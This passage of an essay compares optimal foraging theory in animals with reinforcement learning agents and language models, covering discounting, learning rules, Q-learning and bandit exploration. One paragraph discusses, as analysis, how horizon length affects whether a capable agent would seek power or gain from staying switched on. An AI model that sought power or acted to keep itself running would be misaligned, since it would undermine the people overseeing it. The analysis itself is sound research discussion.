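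According to Nonacs, the starlings stayed longer than the theorem predicted more often than they left early, and energy for the chicks' growth was the currency that predicted their behavior best. Cuthill and colleagues are more positive about the theorem, writing that a model of rate maximization accurately described the average number of prey per visit. The two accounts can be reconciled if the better currency was also a rate, such as energy for the chicks per minute after subtracting what the family used. If flying uses more energy than waiting at the dispenser, the best stay is then longer, and an optimal parent would seem to overstay under a model that ignored the difference.

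*Mortality risk vs. food quality trade-offs in a common currency* (Nonacs and Dill, 1990) reports a better test, because the ants in its experiment faced a choice for which two currencies made different predictions. Food and danger are usually hard to compare because they come in different units. For an ant colony, however, the workers lost and the young raised can both be measured as a change in colony size.

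Nonacs and Dill offered 12 ant colonies a choice between two feeding sites. The food was a liquid diet at one of five strengths, from full to one-sixteenth. When both sites were safe, the colonies always preferred the richer one. The experimenters then put a large ant of another species on the trail to the richer site, where it killed some of the foragers. They had separately measured how much colonies grew on each diet, so they could calculate how much a colony could gain from the dangerous site, both in calories and in growth.

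These two measures can rank the same choices differently. Colonies grew about as well on the half-strength diet as on the full-strength one. A colony choosing between those two would get twice the calories per load at the dangerous site but hardly any extra growth, so it would have little reason to risk its workers. Between half strength and one-sixteenth, the difference in calories per load would be slightly smaller, but the difference in growth would be larger if colonies grew worse on the weakest diet.

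The ants' choices followed growth. In *Is Satisficing an Alternative to Optimal Foraging Theory?*, Nonacs and Dill (1993) report that growth explained 82% of the variation in how much the colonies used the dangerous site ($R^2 = 0.819$). The result for calories was not significant ($R = 0.081$), and even if that figure is a misprint for $R^2$, calories explained only 8% of the variation. The colonies used the two sites equally at about the point where the extra growth made up for the workers they lost.

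This is strong evidence for a currency error in the energy model, mainly because Nonacs and Dill measured growth on each diet independently of the choices being explained. However, when neither site was dangerous, the ants preferred full-strength to half-strength food, even though the difference in growth was too small to detect. That preference didn't reduce their growth, so it doesn't contradict the growth model, but only the energy model clearly predicted it.

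### Impatience as a currency

An animal might also value food, as the modeler assumes, but discount food that arrives later. Such an animal should overstay in a patch, because leaving means giving up food now for food after the trip.

*Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks* (Kane, Bornstein and colleagues, 2019) tested this with eight rats that pressed a lever for sugar water. Each press in a patch produced less than the last, and a rat could leave for a fresh patch by poking its nose into a port and waiting. One experiment doubled both the rewards and all the delays. This leaves the rate of reward unchanged, so the marginal value theorem predicts the same number of presses, but the rats made about two more per patch. Another experiment moved three seconds of waiting from after each reward to before it. The total time was again the same, but the rats left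 about two presses earlier.

Both results make sense if the rats preferred rewards to come sooner, but not if they were maximizing their long-term rate of reward. The model that fitted best had separate discount rates for the near and distant future. For some of the rats, a version fitted to their foraging predicted their choices in a different task as well as a version fitted directly to that task did.

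But Kane and colleagues had to infer the discount rates from how the rats behaved. They also note that earlier attempts to predict foraging from discounting measured in other tasks had failed. If researchers can try several forms of discounting and fit each one to the animal, it isn't very surprising when one fits well. A much better test would be to set an agent's discount rate in advance and see how long it stays.

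### Twelve agents with known discount factors

Wispinski and colleagues ran a test of this kind on artificial agents, posting their results in 2022 and publishing them in 2023. The agents are old by AI standards, but the experiment is still unusually clear. The team trained 12 agents with neural-network policies for 120 million steps each, with three agents at each of four discount factors.

The agents lived in a flat simulated world, 32 meters on a side, with two dome-shaped patches. An agent earned reward on every step it spent inside a patch, and the reward fell by about 1% per step. Entering one patch restored the other to full value. The patches darkened from white to black as they ran down, so an agent could see the current reward directly. The distance to the patches varied between 5 and 12 meters during training, and the researchers tested each agent at 6, 8, 10 and 12 meters.

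This setup is close to the one the marginal value theorem describes, and the agents behaved roughly as it predicts. They left patches well before the reward ran out and stayed about 10 steps longer for each extra meter of distance. But they overstayed by 15.8 steps on average across all the distances. Many animals overstay, and a biologist who saw only this behavior could have counted the agents as another example.

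However, the theorem wasn't the right standard for these agents. It maximizes average reward per step, while their training maximized discounted reward. To see how much difference this makes, let $g'(s)$ be the rate of reward after $s$ steps in a patch, $T$ the travel time and $t$ the length of each stay. The discounted value of arriving at a fresh patch, and repeating the same cycle forever, is

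$$V(t) = \frac{\int_0^t \gamma^s g'(s)\,ds}{1 - \gamma^{\,t+T}}.$$

The numerator is the discounted reward from one visit. Dividing by the denominator adds the rewards from later visits, each worth $\gamma^{\,t+T}$ times the one before. The best stay is the $t$ that maximizes $V(t)$.

In the worked example with 50 steps of travel, the best stay is 86 steps without discounting, 88 with $\gamma = 0.999$, 96 with $\gamma = 0.995$, and 109 with $\gamma = 0.99$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward on the far side of a 50-step trip is worth about 60% of the same reward now, so the agent does better by staying longer in a poor patch. An agent that stayed 109 steps would be following its objective exactly, but an observer who used the theorem would conclude that it left 23 steps late.

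Wispinski and colleagues used simulation to calculate a discounted optimum for each agent from its own discount factor and average travel time. The agents stayed an average of only 0.9 steps longer than this optimum, a difference that was not distinguishable from zero. The theorem's original predictions were also more accurate for agents that discounted less, as expected if discounting caused the error.

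I find this a more convincing rescue of an optimality model than most in biology. The researchers chose the discount factors before training, so they couldn't adjust them to fit the observed stays. They also trained agents at several discount factors, which no one can do with starlings.

With only 12 agents, the standard error on the 0.9-step average was 2.8 steps, so the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 steps too early to 7 steps too late. This range rules out an error of 15.8 steps but doesn't show that the agents were exactly optimal. The average also hides errors that cancel out. Even by the discounted standard, the agents overstayed at 6 and 8 meters and left too early at 12. They adjusted to distance, but not enough, as rats did in one of the recent studies. The simulated optimum also took each agent's travel time as given, so comparing the agents with it couldn't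 show whether they wasted time on the way.

A more recent experiment shows that correcting the objective won't always help. In *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025) trained agents on a two-dimensional version of the task and compared them with the undiscounted theorem. One agent used an algorithm called DreamerV2 to learn to predict its surroundings and plan with those predictions. Its stays were close to the lengths the theorem predicts, though they tended to be too long. Another agent, trained with PPO, a common algorithm that learns without making such predictions, was far off and stayed longest on the map where it should have stayed for the shortest time.

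Discounting can't explain that. At any discount factor, the best stay gets longer as the trip gets longer, so the shortest trip should never produce the longest stay. More likely, the PPO agent hadn't learned the task well. Fonseca and colleagues trained their agents for 1.5 million steps, an eightieth as many as Wispinski's, and didn't tune any of the algorithms. A third algorithm showed no sign of learning.

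### What a training run optimizes

The discount factor is only one of the things that can separate the objective of a training run from the reward that people usually mention when they describe it. A fairly general form of the objective is

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{L-1} \gamma^t \left(r_t + \beta S_t - \kappa D_t\right)\right].$$

$\mathbb{E}$ means the average over everything that might happen, and $r_t$ is the training reward at step $t$. $L$ is the length of an episode, after which the environment resets. $S_t$ is the *entropy* of the policy, which measures how evenly it spreads its probability over the available actions. Engineers often add a bonus for entropy so that the agent keeps exploring instead of settling on one action too early. $D_t$ measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. Engineers who train language models by reinforcement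 learning often add a penalty for this movement, using a copy of the model from before that training as the reference. The weights $\beta$ and $\kappa$ set how much the bonus and the penalty count.

Some runs leave out some terms. Fonseca and colleagues gave the entropy bonus in PPO a weight of zero, used episodes of 1,500 steps, and set the discount factor to 0.995 for DreamerV2. Terms that look alike can also have different effects. PPO often includes a penalty for moving away from the policy's previous version, which slows each change but doesn't keep the policy near a fixed starting point. A penalty for moving away from a reference model does keep it near one.

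Suppose a robot stands in a hall with two doors, each leading to a room. One room gives 2 points per step and the other gives none, but the robot doesn't know which is which. Either door locks behind it. If it picks a room immediately, its expected reward is 1 point per step. It can instead spend ten steps in the hall reading a sign that identifies the room with points, then collect 2 points per step for the rest of the episode. Staying in the hall to read the sign keeps both rooms available until the robot knows which one gives points.

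In an episode of $L$ steps with no discounting, going straight in is worth $L$ points on average, while reading first is worth $2(L - 10)$. Reading is better only if the episode lasts more than 20 steps. In an endless episode with discounting, reading is better only if $2\gamma^{10} > 1$, which requires a discount factor $\gamma$ above about 0.933.

| Training setup | Go straight in | Read the sign first | Optimal choice |
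|---|---|---|---|
| 100-step episodes, no discounting | 100 | 180 | Read first |
| 15-step episodes, no discounting | 15 | 10 | Go straight in |
| Endless, discount factor 0.99 | 100 | 181 | Read first |
| Endless, discount factor 0.9 | 10 | 7 | Go straight in |

The rooms and the rewards are the same in every row. Someone who knew only those would naturally predict that the robot would keep its options open, and would be wrong about half the setups. This matters for the prediction that capable agents will seek power, because power-seeking often means giving up something now in order to have more choices later. If the objective gives too little weight to later steps, that trade no longer pays. Similarly, an agent optimizing over a 15-step episode gains nothing from still being switched on afterward. (Whether a trained agent's own goals would stop at the end of the episode is a separate question.)

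But a short horizon doesn't always remove the benefit. If the sign took only two steps to read, the robot in the 15-step episode could expect 26 points from reading it and 15 from going straight in. The result depends on how long an option takes to produce its benefit compared with the length of the objective's horizon.

A penalty for leaving a reference model can change the prediction even if the horizon is long. Take the 100-step episode, and suppose the reference model reads the sign only 1% of the time. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the penalty applies once, to the choice between reading and going in. The policy that maximizes expected points minus the penalty multiplies the reference model's odds by a factor that depends on the difference in points:

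$$\frac{P(\text{read})}{P(\text{go in})} = \frac{0.01}{0.99}\; e^{(180 - 100)/\kappa}.$$

With $\kappa = 10$, the optimal policy reads the sign 97% of the time. With $\kappa = 20$, it does so only 36% of the time, even though reading is worth 80 more points. The robot would still be maximizing its training objective, but an observer who left out the penalty would think it usually made the wrong choice.

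## How learning reaches the optimum or stops short of it

Even when a modeler has an agent's objective exactly right, the agent may have to learn what to do, and it can settle on behavior that falls short of the optimum. Optimality models of animals usually assume that learning reaches the optimum, an assumption Fawcett and colleagues named the behavioral gambit.

Fawcett and colleagues argue that it is sometimes wrong to assume that an animal responds optimally to each situation. Selection can't shape the response to every situation separately. It can only favor one learning rule over another, depending on how well each does across the situations that animals meet, and a rule that does well overall may do badly in some of them. They therefore recommend treating the learning rule, not the behavior it produces, as what selection shapes. This is convincing as a general point, but to predict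 what a particular animal will do, a biologist needs to know which rule it uses and what behavior that rule leads to.

### Learning what each option pays

One of the simplest candidates is the *linear operator rule*. The animal keeps an estimate $V$ of what each option pays. After choosing an option and getting a payoff $P$, it updates that option's estimate:

$$V \leftarrow (1-\alpha)V + \alpha P.$$

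The learning rate $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the estimate moves a tenth of the way toward each new payoff.

Suppose an option's payoff varies randomly around a fixed average, with standard deviation $\sigma$. With a constant $\alpha$, the estimate moves toward the true average but never settles there, because each new payoff disturbs it. In the long run its standard deviation is $\sigma\sqrt{\alpha/(2-\alpha)}$, or about $0.23\sigma$ for $\alpha = 0.1$. However long the animal lives, its estimate will be no more precise than an average of 19 payoffs. If $\alpha$ shrinks over time, the estimate settles, but the animal gets slower to notice changes. In a world that keeps changing, a constant $\alpha$ can be better. Groß et al. (2008) studied a problem in which the chance of reward from each option drifts at random, and an agent has to keep sampling for as long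 as it lives.

The animal also needs a way to turn estimates into choices. Dridi and Lehmann (2015), in *A model for the evolution of reinforcement learning in fluctuating games*, use a standard rule that makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to $e^{\lambda V}$, where $V$ is the option's estimated value. If two options have estimates of 0.5 and 0.3, an animal with $\lambda = 5$ chooses the better one 73% of the time, so it keeps losing reward by choosing the poorer one. An animal with $\lambda = 20$ chooses the better one 98% of the time, but if bad luck early on gives it a low estimate of that option, it may hardly ever try the option again and correct the estimate.

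Learners can also lose to individuals whose behavior is fixed from birth. In *Decision Making by Learning Rules in a Frequency Dependent Task*, Afshar (2015) simulated groups whose members could either search for food or join others that had found some. Individuals using the linear operator rule, a learning rule, competed with fixed individuals for 500 generations. When the environment never changed, individuals that always searched or always joined came to dominate. Afshar also tested the rule on four flocks of five zebra finches. The birds joined others more often when patches varied in quality, which Afshar counts as support for the rule.

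Knowing more about the alternatives doesn't always help a learner. Dridi and Lehmann compared trial-and-error learners with learners that could also work out the payoff their other action would have brought. The better-informed learners tended to win when partners changed at random. But trial and error could win when the same two individuals kept meeting in games that reward cooperation, even with no penalty for the extra computation. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, defecting brings a higher payoff than cooperating whatever the partner does. A learner that checks the alternative will keep discovering this, and two such learners can end up defecting against each other and getting lower payoffs than two cooperators would.

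### Great tits and the two-armed bandit

The risk of giving up on a good option too early is part of a general problem called the *multi-armed bandit*, named after slot machines. In this problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and learns about an option only by choosing it.

Suppose a bird knows a perch that gives one item of food on half of its hops. A new perch gives an item either every time or never, with a one-in-four chance that it's the good kind. On its next hop the bird can expect 0.5 items from the old perch and 0.25 from the new one, so a bird that always picks the higher estimate will never try the new perch, even though one hop there would show which kind it is. With $n$ hops left, trying it loses an average of 0.25 items on the first hop and gains an average of $\tfrac14 \times 0.5 \times (n-1)$ items over the rest. The bird should try it if it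 has more than three hops left. With 150 hops left, trying it raises the expected total from 75 items to about 93.

In *Test of optimal sampling by foraging great tits*, Krebs, Kacelnik and Taylor (1978) let birds choose between two perches. Each perch gave food on a fixed proportion of hops, and the birds didn't know which was better. The researchers computed the best policy by working backward from the end of the session. The best policy was to sample both perches for a while and then commit to one, sooner if the difference between them was large. The birds approximately followed this policy.

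The timing of the switch is the informative part of the result, because almost any sensible learning rule would eventually lead a bird to the better perch, but many would sample for too long or not long enough. This is some of the better evidence for the behavioral gambit, although the problem was simple, with food arriving right after the hop that produced it.

### Matching and melioration

Some learning rules settle on suboptimal behavior even with plenty of sampling. In 1961 the psychologist Richard Herrnstein reported that pigeons pecking at two keys divided their pecks in about the same proportions as the food they got from each. Psychologists call this the *matching law*. Herrnstein and Vaughan later proposed an explanation called *melioration*: the animal shifts toward whichever option has been yielding more reward per choice, and stops when the two yield the same.

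Suppose a bird divides its visits between a berry bush and a lawn. Berries take time to ripen, so the bush yields less food per visit the more often the bird goes there. If $x$ is the share of visits that go to the bush, the bush yields $10 - 8x$ units of food per visit, and the lawn always yields 4.

| Share of visits to bush | Bush, per visit | Lawn, per visit | Average over all visits |
|---|---|---|---|
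| 0% | – | 4 | 4.00 |
| 37.5% | 7 | 4 | 5.13 |
| 50% | 6 | 4 | 5.00 |
| 75% | 4 | 4 | 4.00 |
| 100% | 2 | – | 2.00 |

A bird that meliorates will keep shifting toward the bush until it makes 75% of its visits there. It then gets 75% of its food from the bush, as the matching law predicts, and averages 4 units per visit, the same as it would if the bush didn't exist. The most it could average is 5.13, by making only 37.5% of its visits to the bush, even though the bush then yields nearly twice as much per visit as the lawn.

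Melioration fails here because it compares average payoffs, and an extra visit to the bush also lowers the payoff of the other visits there. The average over all visits is $x(10-8x) + 4(1-x)$, which is highest where $10 - 16x = 4$, at $x = 0.375$. The left side of that equation is what an extra visit to the bush adds after subtracting the berries it takes from the other visits.

Melioration does well in other settings. If each perch yields food a fixed proportion of the time, as in the great tit experiment, melioration leads the bird to settle permanently on the better perch. If food becomes available on a timer and stays available until the bird collects it, as in many experiments on matching, matching gets the bird nearly as much food as possible. So a biologist who saw matching in one of those experiments couldn't tell whether the animal was maximizing or meliorating.

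Reinforcement learning can go wrong in the same way. An algorithm with a discount factor of zero counts only the immediate payoff of each visit, so it will drift toward the bush as a meliorating bird would. An algorithm that counts later rewards too can do better, because its return from a visit to the bush includes the smaller payoffs that follow.

### Learning when to leave a patch

To follow the marginal value theorem exactly, a forager needs to know the habitat's average intake rate, which it can't know on arrival. McNamara and Houston showed in 1985 that it can learn to behave optimally by dividing all the food it has found so far by all the time it has spent, treating the result as the habitat's average, and leaving each patch when its intake falls to that rate.

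In the earlier worked example, travel takes 50 steps and the best stay is about 86 steps. Suppose the forager estimates its average intake rate from only its most recent round of travel and feeding. If it starts with an estimate of 0.2 units per step, when the best achievable is 0.424, it stays in the first patch for 161 steps. That round yields 0.379 units per step, so it stays 97 steps in the next patch and 86 in the one after that.

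Without randomness, the procedure reaches the optimum almost immediately, but real foragers have good and bad rounds. If the rate from a single round typically varies by 30%, an average over 100 rounds will still be off by about 3%, and halving that error takes 300 more rounds. McNamara and Houston's result is about the long run, and no finite amount of experience brings the forager exactly to the optimum.

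A forager doesn't need to reach the optimum exactly, because intake changes little near it. An estimate that is 10% too high or too low reduces intake by only about 0.4%. People seem able to get somewhere near the optimum. In *Learning the opportunity cost of time in a patch-foraging task* (Constantino and Daw, 2015), the average rate of reward changed between blocks of trials, and people adjusted how long they harvested each resource.

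Cuthill and colleagues tested how many past trips starlings average over. To reach a new patch, each of six birds had to fly between two perches either 5 or 60 times, chosen at random for each trip. Within a patch, each food item took more hops to earn than the one before. Because the length of the last trip didn't predict the length of the next, the best policy was to take about the same number of items every time. Instead, the birds took about 0.8 more items after a long trip than after a short one. Trips before the last one had no detectable effect.

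The researchers tested whether long trips affected the birds' behavior simply by leaving them with emptier crops. They gave six other starlings patches that supplied up to five items at a steady rate and then nothing. These birds usually took all five whether the trip had been long or short, as a rate maximizer should in such a patch. The digestive explanation does not predict this result.

Cuthill and colleagues found that following recent trips is the best policy in a different kind of environment, where long trips tend to cluster and conditions change over time whether or not the bird is travelling, as they might during a spell of strong wind. Their calculations suggested that, across a wide range of environments, tracking recent trips to some extent does better overall than pure averaging, though it does slightly worse in some of them. They also considered that the birds might have been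 acting as if foraging could end at any moment, or maximizing something other than their rate of intake. If the starlings follow recent trips because doing so works well across many environments, then they have a good learning rule that gives the wrong answer in this cage, which is the kind of case Fawcett and colleagues had in mind.

The wrong answer reduces intake only slightly, though. If trips in the worked example took 20 or 80 steps at random, still averaging 50, a forager that treated every trip as typical would stay 57 steps after a short trip and 105 after a long one. It would lose about 2.3% of its intake compared with staying 86 steps every time. A forager that adjusted half as much would lose about 0.5%. The starlings also adjusted less than they would have by treating every trip as typical.

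The evidence from other birds is mixed. Nonacs's survey describes pigeons that responded to the last trip in the same way, but it also describes a 1994 experiment with varying travel times in which 11 of 12 starlings behaved as the theorem predicts.

### What the proof for Q-learning requires

For some machine learning algorithms, mathematicians have proved that learning reaches the optimum. The best-known example is *Q-learning*. The agent keeps a table with an entry $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in each state $s$, which estimates the return from taking that action and acting optimally afterward. When the agent takes action $a$, gets reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$, it updates one entry:

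$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right].$$

Q-learning applies the linear operator rule to a different payoff: the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, as estimated in the agent's table of action values. An action's estimated value can therefore include rewards that come much later, which isn't possible under the original rule.

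In 1992 Watkins and Dayan proved that the table of values in Q-learning converges to the true optimal values if certain conditions hold. The problem must be a finite Markov decision process with bounded rewards, and the agent must be able to tell which state it is in. It must try every action in every state infinitely often. The learning rates for each entry must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, so that the agent can correct any starting error, but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite, so that random noise dies away. A rate of $1/n$ at the $n$th update meets both requirements, but a constant rate fails the second. Updating one entry must also leave the others unchanged.

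Deep reinforcement learning usually breaks most of these conditions. Training ends after a finite number of steps, and agents spend most of their training in the states their current policy leads to. Engineers often keep the learning rate constant. The agent may see only part of its surroundings, such as a small window of a larger map. A neural network replaces the table, so every update to one estimate changes many others.

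The last change can do more than slow learning down. Imagine a network with one weight $w$, which estimates the value of state A as $w$ and the value of state B as $2w$. A always leads to B, and no reward ever comes, so both values should be zero. An update at A moves $w$ toward $\gamma \cdot 2w$:

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha(2\gamma w - w) = w\,[1 + \alpha(2\gamma - 1)].$$

If $\gamma$ is more than 0.5 and the agent keeps updating only at A, $w$ grows without limit. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, it grows more than 10,000-fold in 100 updates. If the agent stored each state's estimate separately in a table, the same updates would move A's estimate toward B's without changing B's. Updates at B would pull $w$ back down, so the risk of runaway growth depends on how often training includes each state.

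Engineers have developed many techniques for keeping training stable, and deep networks have learned to play Go and many other games extremely well without satisfying the proof's conditions. These conditions guarantee success, but an algorithm that violates them can still succeed. Because the proof doesn't guarantee that a deep network will reach the optimum, how close it comes has to be measured.

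### Three algorithms on one patch task

In the foraging experiment by Fonseca and colleagues, DreamerV2 was the only one of three algorithms to come near the marginal value theorem's predictions. R2D2, a deep-network descendant of Q-learning, was the only one that didn't learn the task at all. Fonseca and colleagues suggest that it may have overestimated the value of staying in a patch, though they didn't test this.

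DreamerV2 learns a predictive network, called a *world model*, and uses it to train the policy on imagined sequences, here 15 steps long. Fonseca and colleagues conclude that the efficient behavior came from the ability to anticipate, and not from reward maximization alone.

Their experiment can't support that conclusion, because the agents also had very little training and no tuning. Wispinski and colleagues trained agents without a world model for 80 times as long on a similar task, and those agents came close to the optimum for their objective, so a world model isn't necessary for learning to forage well. The PPO agent also took needlessly long routes between patches, which suggests that it hadn't yet learned to get around, let alone when to leave a patch.

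Both experiments are consistent with a more modest conclusion, that an agent with a world model may need less real experience because it can also practice on imagined experience. Testing whether a world model also leads to a better final policy would require tuning the PPO agent, training it until it stops improving, and then comparing it with the world-model agent.

### Networks that learn to learn

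Gradient descent can also produce a network that is itself a good learner. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained networks with memory on large families of related tasks, including prediction problems and two-armed bandits. Each task was new, so a network could do well only by learning from what it had seen in that task. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the Bayes-optimal solution, which makes the best use of the evidence.

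A coin-flipping task shows why this can happen. Each sequence comes from a new coin, whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After every flip, the network gives a probability $p$ that the next one will be heads, and its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If three of the first four flips are heads, the chance of another head is $(3+1)/(4+2) = 2/3$, averaged over all possible coins and weighted by how probable each coin is given those flips. The average loss is therefore lowest when $p = 2/3$, which is also the Bayesian answer. The network can be trained this way without being given Bayes' rule or any coin's true bias.

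*Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to sequences from sources that switched without warning. Several types of network, including transformers (the design behind language models), learned to approximate the known Bayes-optimal predictors.

Here gradient descent shapes how the network learns, as natural selection shapes how animals learn. The network then learns about each new coin without any change to its weights. The behavioral gambit holds up well in these experiments, but the conditions are about as favorable as possible. The network gets immediate feedback on every prediction, and its training covers the whole family of tasks it is tested on.

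### Language models that explore too little

Language models learn mainly by predicting text, which doesn't directly train them to explore. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model on bandit problems described in words. On each of 50 turns, the model saw a list of colored buttons and the results of its earlier presses, reasoned briefly, and chose a button to press.

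With ten buttons, the smallest model pressed only 40% of them on average, and the two larger models pressed 65%. Almost all of this exploration took place in the first ten presses. After that, the models mostly kept pressing the best button they had found. The smallest model also tended to copy whichever button appeared most often in its history, even if that button gave low rewards, while the largest model mostly did not.

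Schmied and colleagues compared the models with a standard algorithm called UCB, for "upper confidence bound". A common version chooses the option with the highest value of

$$\bar r_a + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{N_a}},$$

where $\bar r_a$ is option $a$'s average payoff so far, $N_a$ is the number of times the agent has tried it, and $t$ is the number of choices so far. The second term is large for options the agent has rarely tried, so UCB tries everything at least once and keeps checking options it's unsure about.

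They then asked the largest model to write out UCB, calculate these values and act on them. It identified the right button 87% of the time. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best button it had already tried.

Reinforcement learning on bandit problems raised the smallest model's coverage of the buttons by 12% after 30,000 updates, though coverage fell at first. Adding a one-point bonus for trying each new button during training raised coverage from 50% to 70%. When the largest model had to try every button once before choosing freely, it came close to UCB, so it could choose well once it had the information. The smallest model matched UCB after training on examples of UCB's choices, so the network was capable of a good strategy, but its earlier training hadn't led it to one.

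UCB isn't always the right standard, however. With 20 buttons and 50 presses, the two larger models did better than UCB. Schmied and colleagues call this an artifact of the short session, but the task was to do well within those 50 presses. Trying every button once uses 40% of them, so exploring less than UCB may well have been the better policy.

The Gemma 2 models were small, and far more capable ones have appeared since, but Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, identify a cause of under-exploration that could affect any model trained on text. They found that language models explore less when the actions have meaningful names. This improves performance if the names fit the rewards and severely damages it if they don't. For example, a model might choose a button called "jackpot" and never discover that a button called "empty" pays more. An ordinary bandit algorithm can't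 make this mistake because it treats the names as arbitrary labels.

### What brings learning close to the optimum

The more an error reduces an agent's payoff, the faster the agent can learn to avoid it. Suppose two options differ in average payoff by $d$, and each payoff varies with standard deviation $\sigma$. To detect the difference at two standard errors, the agent has to try each option about $8(\sigma/d)^2$ times. If the standard deviation is 30% of the average payoff, a 20% difference takes about 18 trials of each option, and a 2% difference takes about 1,800. Agents should therefore learn to avoid errors that reduce their payoff a lot long before errors that reduce it slightly. Two experiments in Nonacs's survey are consistent with this. Parasitic wasps spent less time in unprofitable patches as they gained experience, while the variation in pigeons' patch times didn't shrink.

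Delay slows learning for a similar reason. When an algorithm evaluates an action by the total reward over the next $k$ steps, that total includes the random variation in all of those steps. If the steps vary independently, the variance is $k$ times as large as for one step, and the agent needs $k$ times as many trials. An effect that takes 100 steps to appear can therefore take 100 times as much experience to learn as an immediate effect of the same size. World models and estimates like those in a Q-table can reduce the experience needed, but only to the extent that they are accurate.

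Agents also can't learn about actions they don't try, and sometimes an action is worth trying only after the agent has learned something else. For example, the robot can spend ten steps reading a sign before choosing between two rooms. In a 100-step episode, the optimal policy reads the sign and earns 180 points, compared with 100 for going straight in. But an untrained robot hasn't learned what the sign means, so if it reads the sign and then picks a room at random, it loses ten steps and earns only 90 points on average. Reading the sign earns more than going straight in only once the robot picks the right room more than 56% of the time.

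The early updates will therefore tend to make the robot read less often, which gives it fewer chances to learn what the sign means. If it learns to use the sign soon enough, training can still reach the optimal policy. An entropy bonus makes this more likely by keeping the robot reading occasionally. Otherwise the robot may settle on going straight in and keep its 100 points.

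## Satisficing and rules of thumb as rivals to optimization

Some critics of optimality models think agents normally look for an option that is good enough, take it, and never find out what the best one was. A robot that behaves this way might settle for 100 points when it could have had 180.

### Taking the first option that will do

Herbert Simon proposed this view in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* in 1955. Economists at the time assumed that people know what could follow from every option, value each outcome and pick the option with the highest value. Simon found no evidence that people do this in choices of any complexity. In the middle of a chess game, for example, the next eight moves by each player can go in about $10^{24}$ ways. In two such positions, Simon found that a player looking only for a clearly winning line, rather than the best one, could manage by examining fewer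 than 100 sequences of moves.

This procedure is now called *satisficing*. The agent has a threshold, which Simon called an aspiration level. It examines options one at a time and takes the first one that reaches the threshold, even if a later one might be better. Simon suggested that the threshold rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find.

One of Simon's examples is a homeowner who will sell for 15,000 dollars or more. Suppose one offer arrives each day for five days, each is equally likely to be anywhere from 10,000 to 20,000, and the owner must take the last offer if the house is still unsold. A satisficer takes the first offer of at least 15,000. An optimizer works backward from the last day. The final offer is worth 15,000 on average, so on day four the optimizer accepts anything above that. The lowest acceptable offer is 16,250 on day three,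 16,953 on day two, and 17,417 on day one. The optimizer would therefore turn down a first offer of 16,000, which the satisficer would accept.

Over many sales the optimizer averages $17,751 and the satisficer $17,344, or 2.3% less. A satisficer with a threshold of $16,687 would average $17,675, which is $76 below the optimum, but one who held out for $19,000 would average $16,548. How well satisficing does therefore depends on the threshold, and finding the best one takes the same information about future offers that the optimizer needs. Simon thought that a seller without this information would start with a high price, watch the offers come in, and adjust.

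### Rules of thumb for leaving a patch

To apply the marginal value theorem directly, a bird would have to know its current intake rate, which it can't observe because it usually finds prey one at a time.

Biologists have proposed several rules of thumb that a bird could follow instead. Under a fixed-number rule, it leaves a patch after catching a set number of prey. Under a fixed-time rule, it leaves after a set time, whatever it has caught. Under a giving-up-time rule, it leaves when a set time has passed since its last catch, or since it arrived if it has caught nothing.

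How well these rules work depends on how the prey are distributed. Suppose patches hold four items on average, travel takes 50 seconds, and each second the bird has a 1% chance of finding any particular item still in the patch. The table gives the bird's average intake in items per minute under each rule at its best setting.

| Items in each patch | Fixed number | Fixed time | Giving-up time | Best possible |
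|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always four | 1.14 | 1.02 | 0.91 | 1.14 |
| Scattered at random, four on average | Bird gets stuck | 1.02 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Half the patches empty, half with eight | Bird gets stuck | 1.02 | 1.16 | 1.36 |

If every patch holds four items, the bird always knows how many are left, and leaving after the third is optimal. In any other habitat, a bird that leaves only after finding a fixed number of items will eventually enter a patch with too few and never leave.

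If the items are scattered independently at random (a Poisson distribution), the bird can't tell from the number it has found how many remain. Leaving after a fixed time is then optimal, a result that Hutchinson and Gigerenzer (2005), in *Simple heuristics and rules of thumb*, credit to Iwasa and colleagues. The best time is 86 seconds, as in the earlier example, because the expected intake follows the same curve.

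If half the patches are empty, a catch means that seven more items are there. The giving-up-time rule makes some use of this information, since the bird leaves empty patches early and stays longer in full ones. The best policy is to leave after about 30 seconds without a catch, but to stay for six items after making one. Green (1990), in *Can Optimal Foraging Stabilize a Predator-Prey System?*, similarly reports that a very simple rule is almost optimal for prey that follow a negative binomial distribution, a standard model of clumping.

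Green (2004), in *A simpler, more general method of finding the optimal foraging strategy*, points out that leaving a patch when the expected rate of finding food falls to a threshold isn't always optimal. In the case with empty patches, a bird that has gone 20 seconds without a catch has only a 17% chance of being in a full patch. It can expect to find 0.8 items per minute there, well below the 1.36 it can average overall. But it should stay about another ten seconds, because a single catch would show that the patch is rich.

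Experiments can eliminate some of these rules. In *Differential patch-leaving behavior during probabilistic foraging in humans and gerbils*, people collected an average of 11 rewards in rich patches, 8 in medium ones and 5 in poor ones, so they weren't leaving after a fixed number of rewards. They also stayed about 46 seconds in rich patches and 33 in poor ones, which eliminates a fixed time as well. Gerbils also collected more rewards and stayed longer in richer patches.

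A rule of thumb can beat a strategy from an optimality model if the modeler considered too few strategies. In a 1987 model by Caraco and Gillespie, web-building spiders could either stay at one site or move, and neither strategy depended on whether they caught anything. *The Future of Optimal Foraging Theory* describes Green's demonstration that a spider would do much better than with either strategy if it stayed after catching something and left after catching nothing.

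### Ward against Nonacs and Dill

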